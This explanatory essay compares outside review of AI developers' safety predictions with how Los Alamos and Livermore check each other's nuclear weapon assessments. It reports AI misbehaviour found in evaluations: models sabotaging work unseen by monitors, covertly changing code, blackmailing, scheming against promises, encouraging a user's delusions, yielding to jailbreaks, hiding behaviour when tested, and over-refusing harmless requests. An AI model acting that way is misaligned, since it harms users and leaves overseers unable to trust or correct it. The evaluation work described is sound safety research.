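# Independent peer laboratories and the cross-checking of AI safety predictions

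## AI safety claims that cannot be tested in full, and who might check them

A safety prediction is a claim by an AI developer about how a model will behave, or what it cannot do, in conditions that nobody has tested. Developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They make safety predictions when they release a model to the public or start using one internally, and everyone else has to decide how far to believe them. The United States faces a similar difficulty with its nuclear warheads, which it no longer tests by exploding them. Part of its solution is to have two rival design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, assess each other's weapons. AI has no standing arrangement of this kind, but several types of organisation could do part of the job, and some have begun to.

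### Why tests run out

A company that uses its own AI model to write code and run experiments may claim that the model will not sabotage this work, for instance by slipping a hidden flaw into the code. Anthropic made such a claim in 2025 about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, Anthropic put the risk at very low but not negligible and extended the judgement to future models within a stated scope. Neither METR nor Anthropic could have tested models that did not yet exist.

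Even for an existing model, testing it on many tasks cannot rule out rare sabotage. Suppose testers give the model 10,000 tasks and find no sabotage. If the true rate is p per task, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which stays above 5 per cent as long as p is below about 3 in 10,000. A model with a rate just under that could sabotage nearly 300 of a million tasks inside the company, and the test result would still be consistent with that rate. More testing lowers the highest rate consistent with finding no sabotage, but a single act in the wrong place may be enough to do the harm.

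The calculation also assumes that the model treats test tasks and real ones alike. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. In a statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam said that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

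The timing of access also limits outside testing. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, the copy of a model that the developer is about to release, although the developer's staff may have used earlier copies long before. Apollo Research, a research organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks come from this internal use. For example, a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some models stay internal for longer, and outsiders cannot test them without access. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed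 an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

So the developer has to argue from indirect evidence. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, starts with what to expect before examining the model, based on how earlier models behaved, what the training gives a model an incentive to do, and how hard it is to produce a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then adds findings from tests of the model's own behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) poses four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. They are whether training gives an incentive for it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would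 be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters a great deal because, if a model could plan sabotage without leaving a readable trace, a record without incidents would look the same for a safe model and for a skilful saboteur.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards hold

The sabotage claim is mostly about how a model tends to behave. Developers also make claims about abilities and safeguards, and each kind of claim goes wrong in a different way.

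A capability claim sets a limit on what a model can do, for example that it cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. One success refutes the claim, but a failure proves much less, because performance depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Testers who spend an afternoon with a bare model may find it less capable than testers who spend a month building tools around it. OpenAI therefore looks for an upper bound by running its capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model reason the most before it answers. That bound could still be too low if OpenAI missed a better elicitation method. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons,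 and released them with additional safeguards.

A propensity claim concerns what a model does when it could do otherwise, and test conditions matter even more for these claims. OpenAI measures propensities such as how its models respond to requests for disallowed content at its lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. Other researchers deliberately look for misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models to work as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations, and describe agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes. Such results show that a tendency exists under some conditions, but not how often it appears in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from a test about other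 settings, though he does not think the tests are worthless. He also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they do so without any very long-term goal.

A developer's claim that the filters, monitors and permissions around a model will work, known here as a safeguard claim, can be false even when the model behaves exactly as expected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging. Afterwards, the only way to find the gap was to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human turn from the period, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The fault was in how the company had configured its systems, so testing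 the model alone would not have exposed it.

These claims can substitute for one another. A developer that can show its model is incapable of serious sabotage needs to prove little about the model's propensities. As models improve, that argument stops working, and developers have to rely more on claims about propensities and safeguards, which outsiders are less able to examine. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

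### From tests to a decision

Before testing a model, a developer usually sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the model would need stronger safeguards. It publishes them in a safety framework, a document on how it plans to manage risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and add that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. The developer then runs tests to draw out the model's abilities and compares the results with the thresholds. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it judged that neither of the two new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it applied the same safeguards as before. If a model looks dangerous in some field, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests, retest it, fix what failed and test again before deciding whether to release or postpone it. These decisions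 depend on the capability assessment, so if the assessment is too low, the developer may release the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. A safety case is a structured form of this argument. A risk report can cover more than a release decision does, including models that only the company's staff use. Anthropic (2025) wrote its first risk report as a pilot. The company had already determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold in its own policy, so nothing yet depended on the report. It asked an internal team and METR to review the report as practice for a time when something would depend on it. By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing risk reports every three to six months, and that month's report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE.

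In the public version of its April 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help someone misuse AI or that was commercially sensitive. Its technical employees could see the full text, and some external reviewers would see it later. Anthropic said it would ask every reviewer whether the cuts were appropriate.

The length of a safety report does not show how strong its evidence is. By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be very informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had instead based its judgement of what the models could do primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

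### Who might check

An assessor is anyone who judges whether a safety prediction holds and was not on the team that made it. This includes a developer's own review team, such as the one at Anthropic. Assessors outside the company are harder to find, and there are three main candidates.

Rival developers have the staff, the computing power and the daily experience of training frontier models. They already test one another's products to some extent. Lynch and colleagues, whose team included people from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had earlier reported misaligned behaviour in models from across the industry, including Anthropic's. Reviewing a competitor's internal evidence would be harder, because rivals would be asking for information that the competitor may want to keep from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes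 Anthropic describing its November 2026 cuts to a METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Independent evaluators are non-government bodies that test models or review claims but do not train frontier models. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. More specialised evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations. One official in the field told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some now work as embedded evaluators, inside a developer and with some of the access its staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment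 teams. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported several researchers' complaint that OpenAI's terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

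Some governments run institutes that test AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called the AI Safety Institute. In a reply printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes, along with METR, Apollo and a company called Pattern Labs, among the outside bodies it had worked with to validate key risks. It also said that third-party assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An institute answers to a government instead of a board or a donor, but this does not by itself give it the right to demand access. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required developers to submit to third-party evaluation.

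### Commenting on a claim and redoing the work

All of these bodies can comment on a safety prediction by reading the argument, asking for missing evidence and pointing out where the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, publishing separate reviews of the February version and a revised version from March. Such comments can show that a survey of 16 people is limited evidence, but not what the right answer would have been.

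A peer is an assessor able to redo the work under review by its own methods. For a capability claim, the peer must make its own attempt to elicit the ability, with enough time, tools and computing power that failing to find it would be evidence that the model lacks it. For the sabotage claim, the peer needs far more: earlier checkpoints, training data, records of internal use, and a separate way of searching all of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, which could describe either a light check or a full repetition of the work.

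METR's recent work at Anthropic falls between commenting on a company's safety claims and checking them independently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, and made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. However, much of the evidence came from Anthropic, and much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings. The redactions also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody outside could redo its work.

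The value of outside checking depends on whether any of the candidates is a peer, with the competence and access to repeat a developer's work, and on whether the candidates are independent of one another. The second condition is easy to overlook because "independent" usually means independent of the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses the word in that sense when it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Two evaluators could both meet that condition, use the same tools on the same limited data, and make the same mistake, in which case their agreement would be little better evidence than one opinion.

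There are four main views on who should check these claims. Some people favour rival developers, arguing that only a company that trains frontier models can repeat another's work. Others prefer independent evaluators, provided that developers give them enough access and let them publish their findings. Supporters of government institutes say that a state has public authority, and could have secret knowledge and legal powers, that no private body can match. Sceptics would give little weight to any of these checks for now, because they think developers still control most of what outsiders can see and the tests predict too little.

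## How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's weapons

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California both design nuclear explosive packages, the parts of warheads that produce the nuclear explosion. They are peers in the strict sense that each has the staff, computers and data to redo the other's calculations. For forty years they mostly competed to design new weapons, and nuclear tests showed whether the designs worked. They began systematically reviewing each other's weapons only after the tests stopped.

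### From design contests to reviews

The United States opened Livermore in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the new laboratory had a charter to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, runs the US weapons programme.) A second laboratory also lowered the risk that all the country's designers would overlook the same problem. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 it was succeeding. The two laboratories later held more than 50 formal design competitions, and one result was a warhead small enough for submarine-launched missiles.

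Designers competed hard for a place in the test programme. Mother Jones' *Bomb Tribe* (1995) describes the weapon designer Carol Alonso watching "grown men cry" as colleagues harshly criticised their ideas in the contest for the next underground explosion. The explosion then showed whether the design worked, and the National Academies call it in some sense the ultimate "peer review". Reviews between the laboratories were less frequent and less formal than they later became, and tended to follow failed tests. They could still be decisive, as in one famous case when Los Alamos showed that Livermore's concept for an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was infeasible after Livermore had begun testing it.

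The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, according to *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018) by Wallace, then director of Los Alamos. Since then the laboratories have relied on computer simulation, component tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These leave gaps, because parts of the explosive package work only at temperatures and pressures that only a nuclear explosion produces. The roughly 1,000 earlier tests are of limited help because most measured broad results such as yield, the energy a weapon releases, and few measured the physics of particular parts, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Meanwhile the weapons age, and replacement parts may not match the originals exactly.

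In 1995, President Clinton ordered an annual report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without testing. The first intensive cross-check, in 1996 and 1997, covered the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles. One team came from Los Alamos and the Albuquerque site of Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The other team came from Livermore and Sandia's California site. Each team separately reviewed the weapon's design, its test history and the inspection records for stockpiled weapons. This exercise, known as dual revalidation, came close to doing the whole assessment twice. The laboratories did not continue it. According to the National Academies, smaller, less formal reviews replaced it because people saw them as less cumbersome.

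Congress then made a lighter form of challenge compulsory in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003. The act required the head of each of the three laboratories to use a red team, including experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's own assessments.

The NNSA and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore started the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP) in 2008. Under INWAP, a team at one laboratory assesses a weapon that belongs to the other, using its own approaches and computer models, and reports directly to the other laboratory's director. Congress later authorised these teams, known in law as dual validation teams. The law requires each laboratory to use a red team, but it provides only that the head of the NNSA "may" establish dual validation teams, so the deeper check, in which a peer does its own calculations, is optional.

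### A year at Los Alamos

Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads. A separate Livermore team assesses each of these four weapons. The dates below come from *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), a Los Alamos guide to the cycle.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The NNSA sends the Los Alamos director a tasking letter and a detailed plan with due dates. |
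| February | The director formally charters the red team. |
| April | The Livermore teams give preliminary reports to the Los Alamos technical staff. Late in the month, Livermore, Sandia and the NNSA review a draft of Los Alamos's own annual reports. |
| July | The Livermore teams report to Los Alamos's deputy director for weapons. Los Alamos and Sandia issue their final annual reports on the four weapons. |
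| August | The Livermore teams and the red team brief the director, and the red team submits a written report. |
| By 30 September | The director signs the annual assessment letter, addressed to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. |
| December | The Livermore teams deliver their written reports. |
| By 1 February | The President receives the letter, along with a report from the two secretaries. |
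| By 15 March | The President forwards both to Congress, with any comments. |

The red team at Los Alamos reads drafts of the annual reports, interviews managers and staff, and sits in on briefings to the director, so it mostly comments on an existing argument. Los Alamos's annual reports don't contain new calculations either, since they summarise work from the rest of the programme. The Livermore teams do the recalculating, chiefly to assess nuclear performance, though they may also look at materials, chemistry or engineering.

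Los Alamos staff see Livermore's preliminary findings in April, four months before their director hears the briefing, which gives them time to correct a misunderstanding or concede a point before it reaches anyone senior. Livermore's written reports arrive after the deadline for the letter, so the director has to rely on the August briefings when signing it.

The law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the director to include in the letter a concise summary of the red team's findings and recommendations, a discussion of them, and a summary of any evaluation by the other laboratory. The director must also say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem, and identify anything that made it harder to judge the weapons accurately. The two secretaries may add comments, but must send each report to the President "without change". If the President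 does not forward the material on time, the laboratory heads must brief the congressional defence committees on it by 30 March.

The director could still play down an awkward finding, because the red team submits its report to the director, who decides how to condense it for Washington. The Livermore and Sandia experts on the red team probably limit this, since they know what they wrote. Outsiders cannot judge how fairly directors have summarised their critics, because the law requires the submissions to the President and Congress to be in classified form only. Washington also receives a separate letter from the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, who is advised by a group of retired weapons experts. The National Academies report that committee members who had taken part in that group's review found it very valuable, though it lacks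 the technical depth of a true peer review.

### Why the laboratories keep different tools

An equation of state describes how a material's pressure, density and temperature depend on one another. A weapon simulation needs one for plutonium in conditions far outside ordinary experience, where measurements are scarce and scientists fill the gaps with theory. Los Alamos and Livermore take fundamentally different approaches to this and use different simulation codes. Two codes that represent the same physics may still solve the equations with different numerical methods, each of which introduces its own errors.

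Los Alamos and Livermore know that none of their models is perfect, and sharing a model would give them both the same errors. They tend to trust results when teams with different assumptions and methods get similar ones. This trust is reasonable as long as the error is not in something the teams still share, such as the archive of old tests.

When the results differ, the teams look for the reason. Paul Peercy, a co-chair of the National Academies committee, told a congressional hearing that the two laboratories' models do give different answers, and asked "which one is right?" (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016). A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong but not which, so the laboratories have to find an experiment or an old test result that can show which. Peercy therefore argued that the laboratories should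 also build prototypes, because simulations alone would not settle such questions.

### A dispute over method

The laboratories also differed over how to express their confidence in a weapon. In 2001 they started work on a common method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties. Experts first draw up a list of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. For each factor, Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, define a confidence ratio:

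confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty is the possible error in that distance. Goodwin of Livermore and Juzaitis of Los Alamos wanted the ratio of margin to uncertainty to be significantly greater than 1 for every critical factor. GAO noted that they did not define "significantly" in their paper, which first appeared in 2003.

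For the same weapon and data, the ratio of margin to uncertainty can depend heavily on how designers combine errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage of a warhead must release at least 10 units of energy to drive the second, and designers expect it to release 13, a margin of 3. One source of error could shift the result by 1.5 units and another by 2. If the designers add the errors, the uncertainty is 3.5 and the ratio is about 0.86, which is too low. If they treat the errors as independent and take the square root of the sum of their squares, the uncertainty is 2.5 and the ratio is 1.2.

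GAO found that the laboratories differed in how they calculated and combined uncertainties and in how they organised the analysis. Livermore started from "failure modes", credible ways a weapon might fail, for example because of ageing or a redesigned part. Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and set "performance gates", the ranges within which certain physical quantities had to fall at each stage. For the W80, a cruise missile warhead, Livermore showed GAO a single confidence ratio for one key failure mode, but admitted that its way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate, partly because it feared that customers such as the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was.

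NNSA officials defended the differences as complementary and as part of the reason for having two design laboratories. GAO replied that the method could not be a common one unless the laboratories understood their differences and, if necessary, reconciled them. Earlier reviews, including one by the JASON group of scientific advisers, had endorsed the method but called for clearer definitions. The two positions can be combined. Livermore can check a Los Alamos margin only if both mean the same thing by "margin", so they need common definitions. Using the same rule to combine uncertainties is riskier, because a mistake in the rule would mislead both laboratories.

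Neither approach protects against problems that nobody thought to put on the list. Goodwin and Juzaitis called these unknown unknowns the most daunting issues. They proposed using several kinds of reviewer, including outside advisory panels and red teams that could start their own work and follow alternative paths. Their red teams would therefore be more active than the one Shalles describes.

### What the reviews caught

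The laboratories gave the National Academies committee three main examples of problems that outside review had helped to solve.

Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state. They examined where each approach fitted the data and where it did not, and resolved some of their differences. According to the National Academies, this reduced the uncertainty in simulations of the explosive package. The two labs worked as full peers, and the comparison required two developed theories of the same material.

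Sandia staff made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal for an arming, fuzing and firing system, the part of a warhead that controls when it detonates. In-house reviewers missed it. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's nuclear weapons organisation, found it despite not having worked on weapons systems. The US Air Force then made changes to mitigate the problem.

The remaining example is about how plutonium ages in pits, the cores of a weapon's first stage. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much ageing mattered and were designing experiments to find out. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested an approach that gave a better understanding of the problem, and both laboratories adopted it.

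So in two of the three cases, the person who made the decisive contribution was not a weapons designer. An assessor can evidently find a serious mistake, or a better method, without being able to repeat all of the work. A good mathematician can check the mathematics, and nuclear fuel experts know a lot about how radioactive metals behave over time. Someone from another field may also question an assumption that weapons designers learned from the same teachers and no longer notice. But both outsiders depended on the laboratories for access, and in the ageing case the laboratories had to recognise a good idea and use it. Neither case shows that an outsider could have judged whether a complete warhead would work.

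Three examples are too few to show which kind of reviewer finds more, particularly since the laboratories picked them to illustrate the value of outside review. Each laboratory takes part in some 800 reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. The National Academies acknowledge that few reviews have led to major course corrections. They attribute this partly to the quality of the design teams, and they suspect that the greatest benefit may come before the review starts, when designers recalculate everything and notice their own mistakes. If so, a count of what reviewers find understates the value of reviews, because it leaves out the mistakes designers catch when they expect a competent reviewer.

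The committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear example. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been before 1992, when a nuclear test might have exposed a missed problem. Today, an error in the explosive package that both laboratories overlook could stay hidden for decades. However, the committee thought nuclear testing would have found few, if any, of the problems that review found, because a test shows whether a weapon worked but not necessarily why.

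Finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In one case at Sandia, reviewers raised a concern about a deteriorating component, but their results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a robust solution. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy did not act on the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

### How adversarial the system is

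INWAP is less adversarial than the laboratories' history of rivalry suggests. The director of the laboratory under review specifies the issues that the other laboratory's team will assess and receives the results. No funding decision depends on them. Current and former directors told the National Academies that one key to its success was that it had "no winner and no loser". Scientists on both sides share their methods and results in full, and each team learns more about the weapon, so both laboratories already understand it well enough to work on a fault if one is found later.

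A director could fail to ask the other laboratory the right question, either through oversight or to avoid an unwelcome answer. The law is broader than the practice, since it describes the other laboratory's task as an independent evaluation of each warhead's condition. It also requires the red team to challenge both that evaluation and the director's own assessment, so a red team could point out a question that nobody had asked the other laboratory.

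The Reliable Replacement Warhead study of the 2000s was more openly competitive, and it went badly. Los Alamos and Livermore, each with a Sandia team, designed rival versions of a warhead meant to be easier to manufacture and to certify without nuclear testing. Each side criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by managers and officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism led to substantive improvements in both designs, but it also left resentment at the two laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that remained in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. It repealed the section of law on the programme in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile management program* records.

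The National Academies committee strongly endorsed design competitions and wanted more of them, but it objected to how the NNSA had run this one. The designers had no chance to criticise one another's ideas and respond as scientists before they presented their designs to the people who would choose between them. The committee recommended that the NNSA give competitors its requirements and selection criteria in advance, and let them answer criticism at the working level first. Reviewers can be just as demanding in that setting, and designers have less reason to defend a mistake.

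### What could wear the independence away

By 2015, many staff and managers were moving between the two laboratories, and the Department of Energy and the NNSA were encouraging the laboratories to share codes and data analysis methods. Both practices save money and spread knowledge, but they also increase the chance that both laboratories will make the same mistake. Some observers raised this concern with the National Academies committee, which advised the laboratory directors to watch who sat on review panels.

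After the 2016 hearing, Representative Jim Cooper asked in writing whether the quality of review would suffer if the two laboratories had identical governing boards. The study committee's co-chairs replied, in the record of the House Armed Services Committee, that it would not as long as each laboratory's director remained vigilant. This is a weak safeguard, because the directors answer to those boards and might come to share their assumptions. The study committee was firmer in its formal recommendation that Los Alamos and Livermore maintain independent design capabilities with different methods. It thought the benefits were likely to outweigh the extra cost.

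Both laboratories are also losing their staff with hands-on experience of weapon design and nuclear testing. In 2015 the National Academies expected none of these scientists and engineers to remain within about a decade. They had seen confident predictions fail. Two teams that have only compared simulations with other simulations and old data may both be too confident, even if their codes are very different.

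No other American organisation covers the full range of Sandia's work on non-nuclear parts. Its New Mexico and California sites once worked as rivals and reviewed each other's designs, but the California work is now part of a single programme across both sites. Unlike the design laboratories, Sandia can test many of its components and even whole systems with a dummy nuclear package, and commercial companies make similar parts. It also has more formal review procedures than they do, and a standing assessment team that reports to its director. Yet that team has no members from outside Sandia, and the National Academies committee found that outside experts only occasionally joined reviews of components and subsystems. The error that the British reviewer found had passed Sandia's internal reviews. Testing cannot fully replace a peer either, because Sandia officials told GAO that they could not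 afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone and could not test components in the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

### The conditions behind it

The National Academies list what made weapon design succeed during the Cold War, including competent staff, overlapping expertise, different technical approaches and nuclear tests. The experience since 1992 adds some conditions for review without new tests. Nobody has removed them one at a time to find out which matter most, but the system as it stands has relied on all of these:

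1. Both laboratories can do the whole job, and the government pays for the duplication.
2. They use different codes, physics models and methods of analysis, while agreeing on what they are trying to measure.
3. The reviewers have the evidence they need. By law, the teams from the other laboratory have access to all surveillance and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and are to carry out calculations and experiments of their own.
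4. Both laboratories can compare their models with the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests. AI developers have no comparable archive.
5. The weapons change slowly. The W76, W78 and W88 entered the stockpile between 1978 and 1989, so a model that Livermore builds of one of them remains useful for years.
6. Both laboratories work for the same government programme and do not have to protect trade secrets from each other.
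7. Designers can respond to criticism before it reaches their customers, and they do not lose funding because of what an INWAP team finds.
8. The director has to report the challenge to people who can act on it, and nobody above the director may edit that report.
9. The laboratories also let in people from other fields, who have found things that the weapons designers missed.

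## The case for rival developers as checkers

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other because each has the skill to do the other's work. Among AI organisations, rival developers come closest to having that skill, and they compete for the same customers. Supporters of cross-checking think such skilled competitors would find faults that a company's own staff overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tried cross-checking on a small scale in 2025.

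### Why a competitor might find more

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2026 that leading AI companies test each other's models before release. xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let their competitors run a test harness, software that puts a model through a set of tests, on each new model. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he compared the present system to correcting your own homework. He conceded that review by rivals might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. Fortune reported a version in which rivals would get a week or two of early access. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical understanding could review models well, and wanted the government to act only if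 a company was not working to fix a flagged security issue.

Musk's case rests partly on expertise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), written from inside Anthropic, says that much of the work on alignment evaluations, which look for a model's tendency to take harmful actions nobody wanted, happens within developers. The companies publish this work late or not at all, so an outside group cannot simply download the best tests. A rival developer already has its own private tests, written by people with different habits. Bowman and colleagues also think that designing a test scenario involves too many choices for any single team to explore.

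Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that tests able to measure models' security skills accurately were becoming prohibitively expensive because of the computing power they use. A large developer could pay for them. Whether it avoided the other problems Axios described would depend on the company that owns the model. Those problems include having days instead of weeks to test a model, and sharing one connection with other testers and quickly reaching its usage limit.

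A competitor also has a motive to keep looking for problems, because it may win customers if the other company's model proves less safe than advertised. Rivalry should at least make reviewers less inclined to take a developer's word, though it could make them harsher without making them more accurate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the other's models with its own from the same group. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

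Both companies used an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because they would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and may not match the behaviour of ChatGPT or the Claude app. The companies exchanged findings before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

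Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used a version of Opus 4 as an automated auditor. The auditor worked from 250 short instructions, playing a user and inventing a setting around the model it was testing. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the conversations, and in nearly all cases the scoring was blind to the tested model's identity. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns.

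GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as for bomb recipes or advice on attacking sporting events, when their standing instructions encouraged it. A simple request from the simulated user was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious still. o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless or mostly harmless requests in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

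Bowman and colleagues also found that every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In the worst conversations, a model urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, but a few turns later began to encourage the delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3 accepted one simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible story of being poisoned by an oncologist.

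Anthropic also tested how models behave as agents. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to misbehave, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the others. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to differences in the models' capabilities in its set-up. The set-up discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular.

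Finally, Anthropic ran a second automated auditor on each model 50 times with very open instructions. This time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models on misuse. Two of Anthropic's own tests therefore gave different impressions of the same model, which is a reason to be careful with rankings from a single test suite.

OpenAI's tests only partly overlapped with these. They showed the clearest contrast in hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. With web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in the hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more things up. On one set of short factual questions, however, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed there mainly in how willing they were to guess. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder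 of OpenAI, thought the right balance was probably somewhere between the two companies' models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

For scheming, meaning covert misbehaviour and lying about it afterwards, OpenAI used 13 simulated environments that it had designed with Apollo Research. In one, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool before it can get access to it, and then finds that using the tool would produce a much better outcome. OpenAI ran each environment 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed nearly all the environments to catch out its own smaller reasoning models.

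The Claude models did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Both matched o3's perfect score on a basic test of guarding a secret password. They were somewhat weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and were most vulnerable when a harmful request was phrased as a question about the past.

### What the companies learned about their own tests

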